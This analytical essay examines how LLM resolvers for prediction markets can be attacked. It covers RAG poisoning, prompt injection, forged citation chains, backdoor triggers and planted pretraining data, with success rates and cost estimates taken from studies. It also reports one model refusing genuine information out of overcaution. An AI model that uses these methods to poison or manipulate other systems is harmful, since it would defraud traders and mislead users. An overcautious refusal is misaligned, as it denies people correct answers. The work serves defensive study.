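*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system that uses ordinary software instead of the model to weigh sources against each other. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having an LLM answer from retrieved documents. In its standard setup, RobustRAG shows the model one document at a time and collects a separate answer from each. If the question has a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, the software counts each answer as a vote. The model reads a forged page separately from the others, so nothing written on that page can change their votes, and the page controls only one vote.

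Suppose a documents support the winning answer and b support the other. An attacker who replaces k documents does the most damage by replacing k that voted for the winner, which leaves a − k votes against b + k. The result stands if a − k is larger than b + k, which means that

a − b > 2k

For the verdict to survive, the winning margin has to exceed twice the number of replaced documents. If all five Marlow Bay documents support "no", the margin is 5, and the verdict survives two replacements, at 3 to 2. If one of them is an old article predicting approval, the margin is 3, and the verdict survives only one. This is the forum's bound, with the software fixing every weight at 1/n.

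Xiang and colleagues state the condition slightly differently. In their main case, the attacker adds k pages to the search results, which push out the k lowest-ranked pages. The answer is safe if the winner leads by more than k votes among the original pages that remain. The two conditions are the same when all the displaced pages had voted for the winner.

A test of this defence gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions about current events, with the top ten Google results for each. Using Llama 2, the voting system answered 78% correctly, compared with 79% for a system that read all ten results together. The voting system's answer was provably right whatever an attacker put in one of the ten passages for 69% of the questions with Llama 2 and 71% with Mistral 7B. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence. The share of questions with a guaranteed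 answer falls as the number of malicious passages rises, and reaches zero when half the passages are malicious.

Those percentages come from clean documents and known answers, and a live market has neither. But the inequality also applies to a vote that may already include forgeries. If a resolver publishes a vote with a margin above 2k, undoing any k forgeries would not change the winner. From a 9–1 vote, traders could conclude that an attacker would have had to corrupt at least four of the ten documents to change the result, even without knowing whether anyone had tried.

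The extra computation is modest. The multiple-choice system took 0.62 seconds per question instead of 0.38, and across all the tasks RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. That delay matters little for a resolver that runs once per contract.

The larger drawback of reading each document separately is that the model can miss answers that depend on combining them. One document might report that the council approved the line subject to a review, while another explains that the council's rules treat such approvals as provisional. Neither gives the answer alone, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions of this kind to future work. The vote also gives a residents' blog the same weight as the minutes. This stops a forged official page from dominating, but it lets the attacker target whichever pages are easiest to corrupt.

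### What the later designs add

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep the protection while letting the model read several documents together. The system also begins with a separate answer from each document. A smaller language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results. The LLM then answers from the chosen set. With a perfect contradiction checker, the method excludes every malicious document as long as fewer than half are malicious. With an imperfect checker, the proof requires that at most a fifth of the documents be malicious and that the checker's error rates stay within limits. Even then, the probability of success approaches 1 only as the number of documents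 grows.

In a test of the defence on current-events questions, GPT-4o mini read ten documents and answered 76% correctly with no attack. Accuracy fell to 70% when the top search result contained a prompt injection, which is text written to be mistaken for instructions. The same attack cut an undefended system's accuracy from 77% to 49%. On Mistral 7B, the defence raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

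A variant for longer lists of results again weights them unequally. It repeatedly samples documents from the top fifty, and each result is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, so the first is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. In one set of runs, when the malicious page ranked fiftieth, it was among the selected documents for 0.8% of questions, and accuracy was 71.8%. When it ranked first, it was among them for 61.4% of questions, and accuracy was 55.2%.

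Whether that trade is sensible depends on how hard it is to reach the top of the search results. Shen and colleagues consider ranking a good sign of reliability because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to use it because, they argue, attackers can manipulate rankings and timestamps too. Relying on ranking seems reasonable for a presidential election, where thousands of established pages compete, but less so for a tram vote in a small town, where an attacker may have little competition.

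Tan and colleagues' PRA-RAG combines the documents before the LLM answers. It converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, forms all 56 groups of three from eight documents, and looks for a group that lies close to more than half of the others. One poisoned document leaves 35 groups clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. Across six models and four kinds of attack, at a stated poisoning rate of 20%, the LLMs gave the attacker's answer 0–9% of the time. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26–27 for the version of RobustRAG that handles free-text answers.

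PRA-RAG's proof limits how far the combined representation can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same. On a yes/no contract, even a small movement could change the verdict. The 2024 vote ignores differences in quality between sources, but it is probably still the better fit for settlement because its guarantee covers the verdict, which determines what traders are paid. Most of these experiments used small or old models. A stronger model should read individual documents more accurately, which would widen the honest margin.

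### When many outlets copy one report

The weighted average and the vote both count corrupted documents, but a single act of corruption can produce several. Suppose a local newspaper publishes a false report that the council approved the tram line, and five other outlets rewrite it without calling the council. The resolver finds those six articles and four accurate ones, so it counts six votes to four for "yes", although the attacker deceived only one newsroom.

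The inequality still holds here. Six documents are false, so k is 6 and the honest margin would have to exceed 12, which is impossible with ten documents. A trader who set k at 1 because they thought of the attacker as having one page would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee applied.

The same thing happens to the weighted average. If C is the group of sources that depend on the same report, corrupting that report can move the estimate by up to the sum of their weights:

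|P − P′| ≤ Σ w_j, for all j in C

Suppose five equally weighted sources each put an event's probability at 0.1, and three of them copy the same agency story. If that story is false and moves those three to 1, the average rises to 0.64. The forum post's bound assumes that sources are independent, though the post acknowledges that real ones may depend on each other. One reader objected that the number of websites reporting something doesn't show that it's true. The reply was that the model already covers a source that distorts reality on its own, but the model doesn't cover five others repeating that distortion.

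Searching for agreement among sources can make the problem of copied reports worse. Articles copied from one report agree with each other, so Shen and colleagues' system would tend to place them in the same consistent set. Shen and colleagues say that their approach assumes a coherent majority and may struggle where valid views differ, but copying creates such a majority without any independent confirmation.

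A resolver could group documents by origin and give each group one vote. RobustRAG can already group documents, but it groups neighbouring search results rather than articles with a common origin. The origin is easy to identify when a wire story carries the agency's name, but a rewritten article that credits nobody may look like independent reporting. Grouping also reduces the number of votes. If ten documents come from four origins, even a unanimous result has a margin of only four, which protects against one corrupted origin but not two.

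Some contracts depend on a single original source. If only the council's clerk recorded the vote, every accurate article about it relies on the clerk, so reading fifty articles adds very little protection against false minutes.

### Three models reading the same pages

A market can also use several models. Kota's test on Kalshi questions shows how much models' errors overlap even without an attack. He used DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which he calls GPT-5 nano in the abstract and GPT-4o in the results tables. Their confidence-weighted vote got 83.43% of the 1,189 questions right, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. Kota calls this difference of about 12 questions significant but reports no significance test.

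If the models made independent mistakes, the vote should have done much better. With three models that are each right 82% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The vote fell well short of 91% because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% across all questions.

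Kota also had the models debate. Each read the other two models' reasoning and could revise its answer. Final accuracy was only about 76%, a fall of about seven percentage points. He attributes the fall to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones, but by his own counts, debate turned 45 individual answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two answers out of more than 3,500, too few to explain the fall. The models seem to have been less accurate in the debate experiment even before they saw each other's reasoning, perhaps because the prompts were different. The experiment gives no reason to add debate to a resolver, but it's weak evidence that debate itself does harm.

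The models' level of agreement was more useful as a warning of possible errors. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota would automatically settle the 47% of the set where the models were unanimous and confident, and those answers were right 97.87% of the time. But the models were also unanimous in more than half of the majority vote's mistakes, so agreement without high confidence is a much weaker sign that an answer is right.

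None of these tests included an attack on the sources. All three models read the same documents for each question, which made the comparison of their reasoning fair but would be a serious weakness in a resolver, because one false page in the shared results would reach every model. Kota points this out and leaves testing it to future work.

His mistakes include a case where the problem arose without an attacker. For a question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, the search returned ten sources, several of them lists of hosts, and none mentioned him. All three models answered "no", but he did host. Using three models didn't help because they all relied on the same sources, which lacked the fact they needed. A false page could presumably mislead all three in the same way.

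The panel's effect on an attacker's chances depends on how persuasive the page is. Suppose the page fools each model with probability q, independently of the others. It then fools at least two of the three with probability 3q² − 2q³. At q = 0.3 the attacker's chance falls to about 22%, but at q = 0.7 it rises to about 78%. A majority vote makes the more likely result still more likely, even when that result is wrong. If the models' responses to false pages are as correlated as their ordinary errors, both figures would be closer to q.

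Kota suggests that a page that fools only two of the three models would produce a split and trigger human review. That would help, but a page that fools all three with high confidence would lead to automatic settlement. Confident agreement was right 97.87% of the time on evidence that nobody had tampered with, but that figure doesn't apply to evidence written to produce confident agreement. An attacker with many tokens might also be content with a split if the human reviewers are token holders.

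Giving each model its own search engine would make it harder for one page to reach all the models, as long as the engines return different documents. Copied reports would still reach the models, since the copies would appear in several indexes.

A panel offers clearer protection against a problem inside one model, such as a bias planted in its training data. The voting inequality applies to models as it does to documents. One biased model can shift the margin by at most 2, so it could not have changed a 3–0 verdict. Kota's models were unanimous on 82% of questions. But the guarantee assumes that only one model is biased, and developers who train on the same public web pages could all include the same planted text.

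## Experiments with corrupted web sources

The provable limits on one attacker's influence depend on fixed weights or separate votes, and an ordinary LLM resolver uses neither. Researchers have run experiments to measure how much a false page influences such a model. They recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

### Hidden instructions and false evidence

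Suppose the Marlow Bay council has rejected the tram line and an attacker wants the market to settle as "yes". The attacker could publish a prompt injection, perhaps invisible to human readers, that instructs the model to answer "yes" regardless of the other documents. Alternatively, the attacker could publish a fake local news report that the council approved the line. This report contains no instructions to the model, but a model that relies on it can reach the wrong verdict even if its reasoning is sound.

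A resolver never needs to follow instructions in a web page, so developers can train models to ignore them and market operators can try to filter them out. But the resolver gets its facts from web pages, so its resistance to false reports depends entirely on how well the model distinguishes reliable pages from unreliable ones.

Much of the experimental method comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which added five false texts per question to a database of millions of texts and got the models to give the attacker's answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method works only when the search returns more false texts than correct ones. The method also does worse against systems that break a claim into smaller questions and search for each one separately. In a test in *Fact2Fiction*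 (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), it reversed 42.4% and 45.3% of verdicts from two such systems, compared with 57.4% from a simple system.

### False pages among real search results

The broadest of these tests is SearchGEO, which Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They wrote 44 requests for advice, split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave them to 13 models that could search the web. For each request, they invented a product or service for the attacker to promote. In a request about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the attack succeeded if the model recommended the invented product, GlucoBalance Pro.

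A program between the model and the search engine fetched up to ten real Google results and replaced either the first result or the first three with false pages. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted the false pages to match the real ones in depth and tone, and people then edited out signs of machine writing. None of the false pages went onto the public web.

Each model handled every request seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six attacks. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. GPT-5.4 mini also judged whether the final answer recommended the invented product, and a recommendation counted even if it came with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". After the researchers corrected one mistaken judgment, the 572 clean runs contained no recommendations of the invented products.

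| Attack | False pages | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search summary for a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Forged authority with a citation chain | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

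In the citation chain, a forged authority made the claim, a review cited the authority, and a forum post cited both. The chain succeeded in more than a third of attempts, while hidden instructions succeeded in two of 572.

The two hidden-text attacks used the same hiding places on the same page, but one hid commands and the other hid claims written like ordinary evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the commands worked in one case out of 44 and the claims in eight, so whether the model noticed the text doesn't fully explain the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse suspicious instructions, and that a false claim contains no instruction to refuse.

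The choice of model mattered more than the choice of attack. The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% on GPT-5.4 mini to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. A newer or larger model wasn't always safer. Attacks succeeded less often overall on Gemini 3.5 Flash (25.8%) than on Gemini 3 Flash, but citation chains succeeded more often (75.0% compared with 65.9%). The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed the invented product in 52.3% of cases when three false sources agreed.

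Claude's perfect score comes from 44 attempts with each kind of attack. A model that fails 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing all 44, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent. Such a rate would be excellent for shopping advice, but it could still attract attackers to a contract with millions of dollars at stake.

The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, it was 65.7% for cases about consumer technology and 18.2% for cases about finance. Chen and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but an unfamiliar password manager may be more plausible to a model than an unfamiliar fund with remarkable returns.

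### Different sources, repeated sources and search rank

Chen's team also varied the number of false pages, though only with Gemini 3 Flash. One page promoting the product succeeded in 39% of cases, two pages from apparently different sources in 55%, and three in 77%. Repeating a single forged authority two or three times made almost no difference. The model seems to have discounted obvious copies but treated different-looking pages as independent, even though the same attacker wrote them all.

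The position of the pages in the search results didn't matter much either. Three agreeing sources succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. An attacker has to get pages into the ten results, but may not need them to rank first. Rank would matter under a defence that favours highly ranked pages, such as ReliabilityRAG's sampling.

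If three pages out of ten were false and the other seven answered the question correctly, a simple vote among the documents would give the correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash usually gave the answer from the three false pages, but the question was about a product that didn't exist, so the real pages contained nothing about it. A false report of the tram vote should be less persuasive, at least where accurate reports of the same vote contradict it.

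### Why some models resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the false pages looked coordinated and based its answers on the other pages, which is roughly what a resolver should do. GPT-5.4 mini made only 1.36 searches per case on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied largely on what it already knew. Relying on prior knowledge works for a question about established diabetes treatments, but not for one about a council vote held after the model's training.

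A smaller experiment supports this worry. The researchers asked models to recommend add-ons, or "skills", for three AI agent platforms, and planted three false sources promoting a made-up add-on. GPT-5.4 mini accepted the add-on in 17 of 18 cases and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude accepted it in none. GPT-5.4 mini was fooled in under 1% of cases in the main test, which covered a different subject, so that result is poor evidence of how it would handle new events.

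Claude's caution also led it to reject genuine information. It gave no useful answer in any of ten cases about OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, even when nobody had tampered with the results, and in eight it denied that the product or its add-ons were legitimate. These false rejections disappeared when the task was less risky, such as reading flight prices instead of booking flights. They also didn't occur in smaller checks with other products, so the problem may be narrow. But a resolver that dismisses genuine reports because the subject is unfamiliar can pay the wrong side of a market, as can one that accepts a forgery.

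### Tests on fact-checking

Judging whether a claim is true resembles settling a market more than recommending a product does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave models 638 claims about politics, medicine, celebrities and other subjects, each with three documents. They replaced one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The models chose among six labels, from "true" through "half true" to "false", plus "uncertain".

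The experiments used several kinds of poisoned document. One was an official-looking passage with an instruction to ignore the other evidence and choose a particular label. Another was a real article with a decisive name, number, date or causal link changed. For Marlow Bay, this might mean reversing the reported vote count. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 when it judged the claim directly and when it used STEEL, a method that assesses evidence in stages before deciding.

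| Method and attack | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment, planted instructions | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Direct judgment, altered articles | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| STEEL, planted instructions | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| STEEL, altered articles | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Planted instructions sharply reduced accuracy in this test, unlike in SearchGEO. When two of the three documents were planted instructions, direct judgment was right only 7.5% of the time. The difference may be due to the amount of clean evidence, since planted instructions made up at least a third of the documents here but appeared in only one of ten results in SearchGEO. The instructions here were also visible and written to look like official text. Prompt injection therefore remains a risk for a resolver that reads only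 a few pages.

STEEL largely fixed that problem, in part by keeping the raw documents away from the step that makes the final decision. It did not help with altered articles, which GPT-5.4 handled worse with STEEL than without it. An operator who tested only with planted instructions would have concluded that STEEL made the resolver safe.

The exact scores exaggerate how often a yes/no verdict would flip, because calling a false claim "mostly false" counts as an error. Wang and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for near misses. When they altered one of three articles, GPT-5.4's partial-credit score for direct judgments fell from 77.2 to 69.8, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 84.4 to 67.4. These losses are smaller than those in the exact scores, but still large for a single altered document.

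*Fact2Fiction* tested an attack that could work only if a search step retrieved its texts. The test used claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, each with about 820 texts collected from Google searches. The targets were DEFAME and InFact, two fact-checking systems that break claims into smaller questions, both running on GPT-4o mini. Only claims that the systems had judged correctly beforehand were included, and the attack succeeded if it changed a verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

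With about eight false texts per claim, or 1% of the collection, the attack reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's. Planted instructions reversed 19.3% of DEFAME's and 16.1% of InFact's, barely more than texts that simply asserted the wrong answer. Increasing the false texts to 8% of the collection raised the attack's success rate to 63.6% on DEFAME and 59.9% on InFact, but barely changed the rate for planted instructions. In the 1% test on InFact, only about a quarter of the retrieved evidence was false, so the attacker didn't need to supply most of the evidence overall.

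These systems publish a justification with each verdict, and the attack used it to choose which points to contradict. When He and colleagues spread the false texts evenly instead of concentrating them on the points the justification stressed, the attack's success rate against InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Traders have good reason to want a resolver's reasoning published, but publishing it also helps attackers. Hiding it would achieve little if the model is open, because an attacker could run the model beforehand and read its reasoning.

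GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably resist more of these texts. The *GPE* results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, although that test gave them the false documents directly.

### Warnings in the prompt and other defences

The simplest defence is to warn the model. SearchGEO tested a prompt that told three models to rank sources by reliability, check that web domains were authentic, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat everything from the web as possibly hostile.

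| Model | All attacks, no warning | All attacks, with warning | Citation chain, no warning | Citation chain, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The warning made attacks less successful against all three models and stopped every hidden-text attack. It helped much less against citation chains, and not at all on Gemini 3 Flash, where they succeeded in one more case with the warning than without it. The rule about independent sources may be partly to blame, because an attacker who publishes three different-looking pages appears to satisfy it.

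The software around the model can matter as much as the warning. When Chen and colleagues ran the same models inside OpenClaw's standard setup, the success rate of a single forged authority fell from 22.7% to 11.4% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. They didn't determine which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. A market's creator therefore has to test the combination of model, prompt and software that will settle the contract, and commit to that combination.

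Asking a model to check its own work also looks unreliable. In the consumer technology cases where an attack had succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an outside judge that saw only the question and the answer rated them at 0.30. This adds to the doubts about Kota's proposal to settle confident verdicts automatically.

Filters have had mixed results. When He and colleagues removed groups of suspiciously similar texts, their attack's success rate fell from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. The same filter cut the success rate of the older PoisonedRAG attack on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%, probably because that attack's texts are more alike. Looking for unnatural wording was less promising, since the false texts read much like the real ones. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*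 (2026) concludes that existing defences are still insufficient against several newer attacks, including some that need only one document and some that manipulate the search itself.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

All of these defences faced attacks that didn't change in response to them. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let the attack improve over three rounds. Five models searched a fixed collection of 197 million web pages to answer 300 questions, each of which required facts from several documents. For each question, an LLM forged one document containing a wrong answer, and this document competed with real pages for a place in the top five results. After each round, software revised the attack methods using records of what had worked and failed.

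The researchers measured each round twice. First, the models had only the previous round's defence, or no defence in round one. The researchers then added a description of the attacker's current methods to the models' prompt and measured again. Few real resolvers would know so much about an attack in progress.

With no attack, accuracy averaged 82% across the five models and three sets of questions. It fell to 20% in the first round without a defence, and was 29% in the third round with the updated defence. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring, because an answer under attack counted as accurate only if it was correct and the forged document had not affected the reasoning.

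Results varied widely around the averages. On one set of questions, GLM-5.1 fell from 92% to 30% in the first round and recovered to 82% once it had the description. On another, Qwen3-Max fell from 79% to 5% and recovered only to 9%. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and leaving it on might have helped them notice contradictions.

The success rates separate cases in which a model used the forged document as evidence from cases in which it gave no answer because it noticed a conflict it couldn't resolve. The comparison in the table is AuthChain, an earlier attack that tailors a forged text to the question but doesn't adapt.

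| Attack (averages over all models and questions) | Used the forged evidence | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, before the defence update | 51% | 5% |
| AuthChain, after the update | 24% | 14% |
| Adaptive attack, round one, no defence | 27% | 48% |
| Adaptive attack, round three, after the update | 17% | 48% |

The adaptive attack did more total damage, but it did so almost entirely by stopping the models from answering. An attacker who needed a model to accept a particular falsehood would have done better with AuthChain. The figures in the middle column may overstate the number of false answers, since they include cases in which the model used the forgery and still answered correctly.

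### When the resolver can't decide

A prediction market has to pay somebody even when the LLM gives no answer, so its rules must specify a payout or a further procedure for that case. A trader may profit from either, whereas a search assistant's failure to answer is just a nuisance.

Suppose "yes" contracts for Marlow Bay trade at 4 cents after the council rejects the tram line, and an attacker buys 10,000 of them for $400. A wrong verdict of "yes" would pay $10,000. If the rules require an even split when the resolver can't decide, the attacker would receive $5,000 just by confusing the model. If the rules require refunds instead, buying at 4 cents would earn nothing, but a trader who bought at 62 cents before the vote would get their money back.

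The rules might instead say that an event didn't happen unless the evidence establishes that it did. This protects the market against false claims of approval, but if the council had approved the line, a trader holding "no" contracts would only need to create enough doubt about the approval. Forcing the model to choose between yes and no doesn't remove the problem, because a model that can't reconcile its documents would have to guess.

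Sending undecided cases to human arbitrators is probably the best of these options if the arbitrators are honest and quick. But if an attacker can influence them, the attacker benefits from creating confusion, as with a split panel of models.

Failures of this kind also occurred in the fact-checking test. With 1% false texts, the *Fact2Fiction* attack made 65.3% of InFact's verdicts wrong. It fully reversed 46.0% of all verdicts, and the other errors, almost a third of the total, included changes to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

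### How much of this applies to resolvers

None of these experiments used an LLM to settle a market question. The fact-checking tests come closest, but they mostly used claims about matters that people had already investigated. A market contract, by contrast, often settles within hours of the event, when only a few pages about it exist.

SearchGEO also assumed placement, meaning that the search always returned the false pages for the questions the attacker had targeted. Its results are therefore only the second part of the calculation an attacker has to make:

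chance of success = chance of placement × chance that the placed pages change the verdict

If an attacker had a 20% chance of placing three pages and those pages changed the verdict 37% of the time, the attack would succeed about 7% of the time. The 20% is illustrative, and the real chance would vary by contract. In the adaptive test, the forged documents had to compete for a place in the researchers' own search index, not Google's.

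The recommendation task was easier for the attacker in one respect, because the attack counted as a success even if the model listed the invented product alongside several real ones. A resolver has to choose a single outcome. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to pick an unknown name from many options.

The attackers in SearchGEO also worked under restrictions that a real attacker might escape. They couldn't alter government sites, university sites or Wikipedia, so they invented every authority they used and put it on an unfamiliar domain. Someone who can change a page on the council's own website, or get a correction into a real newspaper, can give the model much better evidence. The SearchGEO attackers also used the same false pages against all 13 models, whereas an attacker who rehearses would revise the pages after failures.

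SearchGEO's range of 0.0% to 31.4% therefore does not estimate how often an attacker could make a market settle wrongly. Its finding that false evidence works better than planted instructions probably applies better to markets, because *Fact2Fiction* and, on average, *GPE* found the same. A platform could get more relevant figures fairly easily by running its resolver on old, settled contracts and adding forged reports to the documents from the time.

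Whoever chooses the model would also face a trade-off, because the two most resistant models in SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, are closed, which makes their verdicts harder to verify. Kimi K2.6 was the most resistant model with published weights. It was fooled in 7.2% of cases overall, but in 29.5% of cases that used the citation chain.

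## Experiments with poisoned training data

Poisoning training data has to start much earlier than corrupting sources, which happens in the days or hours before settlement. Nobody can alter the model's weights once the market's creator has committed to them, so the attacker plants text on the web beforehand and hopes that a developer will collect it, along with billions of other pages, and train a model on it.

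### What an attacker can plant before the question exists

Suppose the Marlow Bay contract opens in January 2027 and names a model released in autumn 2026, with training data that ends in April 2026. The attacker would have had to plant the text by then, nine months before anyone wrote the question and fourteen months before the council voted. They would also have had to guess which model the market's creator would choose.

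Some questions are easier to foresee because central banks publish their meeting dates and companies report earnings every quarter. Someone in 2026 can therefore guess roughly what many contracts in 2028 will cover, but they still won't know the outcomes or which side they will want to bet on.

An attacker could plant a specific false fact, a standing bias or a triggered behaviour. The false fact could be background that affects how the model reads the evidence, but planting the outcome itself wouldn't be useful because the event hasn't happened yet. For Marlow Bay, the attacker might plant a claim that the council's rules treat conditional approvals as provisional, which would matter only for a contract that depends on that rule.

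A standing bias is a learned preference that needs no special input to take effect, such as a favourable view of one company or extra trust in one newspaper. It could affect any contract about that company or about events the newspaper covers. But the attacker has to choose the bias's direction when planting it and bet in line with it later.

A triggered behaviour stays dormant until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the model's input. This suits a later contract best, because the attacker can wait for a market worth manipulating and then use the phrase. The phrase still has to reach the resolver, which normally means getting a page into its search results, so the attacker needs both of the attacks Hall describes to succeed. They could avoid planting a page if the trigger were an ordinary name that the market's question would contain anyway, or if they wrote the market's rules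 themselves.

The need to act early is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because the attacker can choose a contract later. Once the model is available, the attacker can test which of the planted ideas took hold and look for contracts that suit them. On Gensyn's Delphi, whoever creates a market also picks the model that settles it, so an attacker can create a market with a question that fits the poison.

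### How much planted text is enough

Developers first train a model on web text (pretraining), then on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data (post-training). An outsider can tamper with pretraining data far more easily than with post-training data, so behaviour planted there is useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, first posted in October 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) provided early evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. Two used a trigger, one to make the model produce gibberish and the other to make it repeat its confidential instructions. The third needed no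 trigger and made the models tend to favour one product over another or make a false comparison, such as saying that California is larger than Texas. The fourth, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests when given a trigger, failed.

Poisoning 0.1% of a trillion-token training set would take a billion planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues considered this rate practical because an attacker could edit an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training set they used. They tried lower rates only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%.

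In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens, but the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens and made up 0.00016% of the training data. A rate of 0.1% would have required about 600 times as many documents.

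This result showed that large models lack a natural protection they had seemed to have, but the 250 documents only taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A second experiment resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Neither behaviour resembles reading conflicting reports about a council vote and settling on the answer the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and they did not test whether the pretraining attacks survive realistic post-training.

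A trader could still profit from gibberish if the rules split the payout when the resolver reaches no verdict. But gibberish is about the easiest failure for an operator to notice, and sensible rules would provide for a rerun.

The same count may well not be enough for a false fact, because the training data usually includes true statements that contradict it. An invented trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so nothing contradicts what the attacker teaches about it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of false statements while continuing to train Qwen models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. That rate rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

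A single attacker could write most of the web's text on an obscure subject, such as a small town's voting rules, but could hardly write half the text on the capital of France, because so many correct statements about it already exist. Obscurity seems to help an attacker mainly by leaving fewer true statements to outnumber, since Churina and colleagues found that familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones when the share of false statements was the same.

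### From a web comment to a training set

All of these experiments added the poison directly to the training data. A real attacker also needs the planted text to be collected and to pass filtering. The chance of this is called the inclusion probability. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimated it for text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites.

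The researchers started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. The table gives the share that passed each stage.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
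| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through about 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, though the paper's introduction puts it at 0.15%. To get 250 documents into the finished training set, an attacker would need to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

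Most of those attempts fail at once because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that worked without one. An attacker limited to those pages would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to find enough places to post. Spam filters and moderators would raise that number further, but the simulation couldn't measure their effect. Other developers also filter training data differently, so 0.13% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

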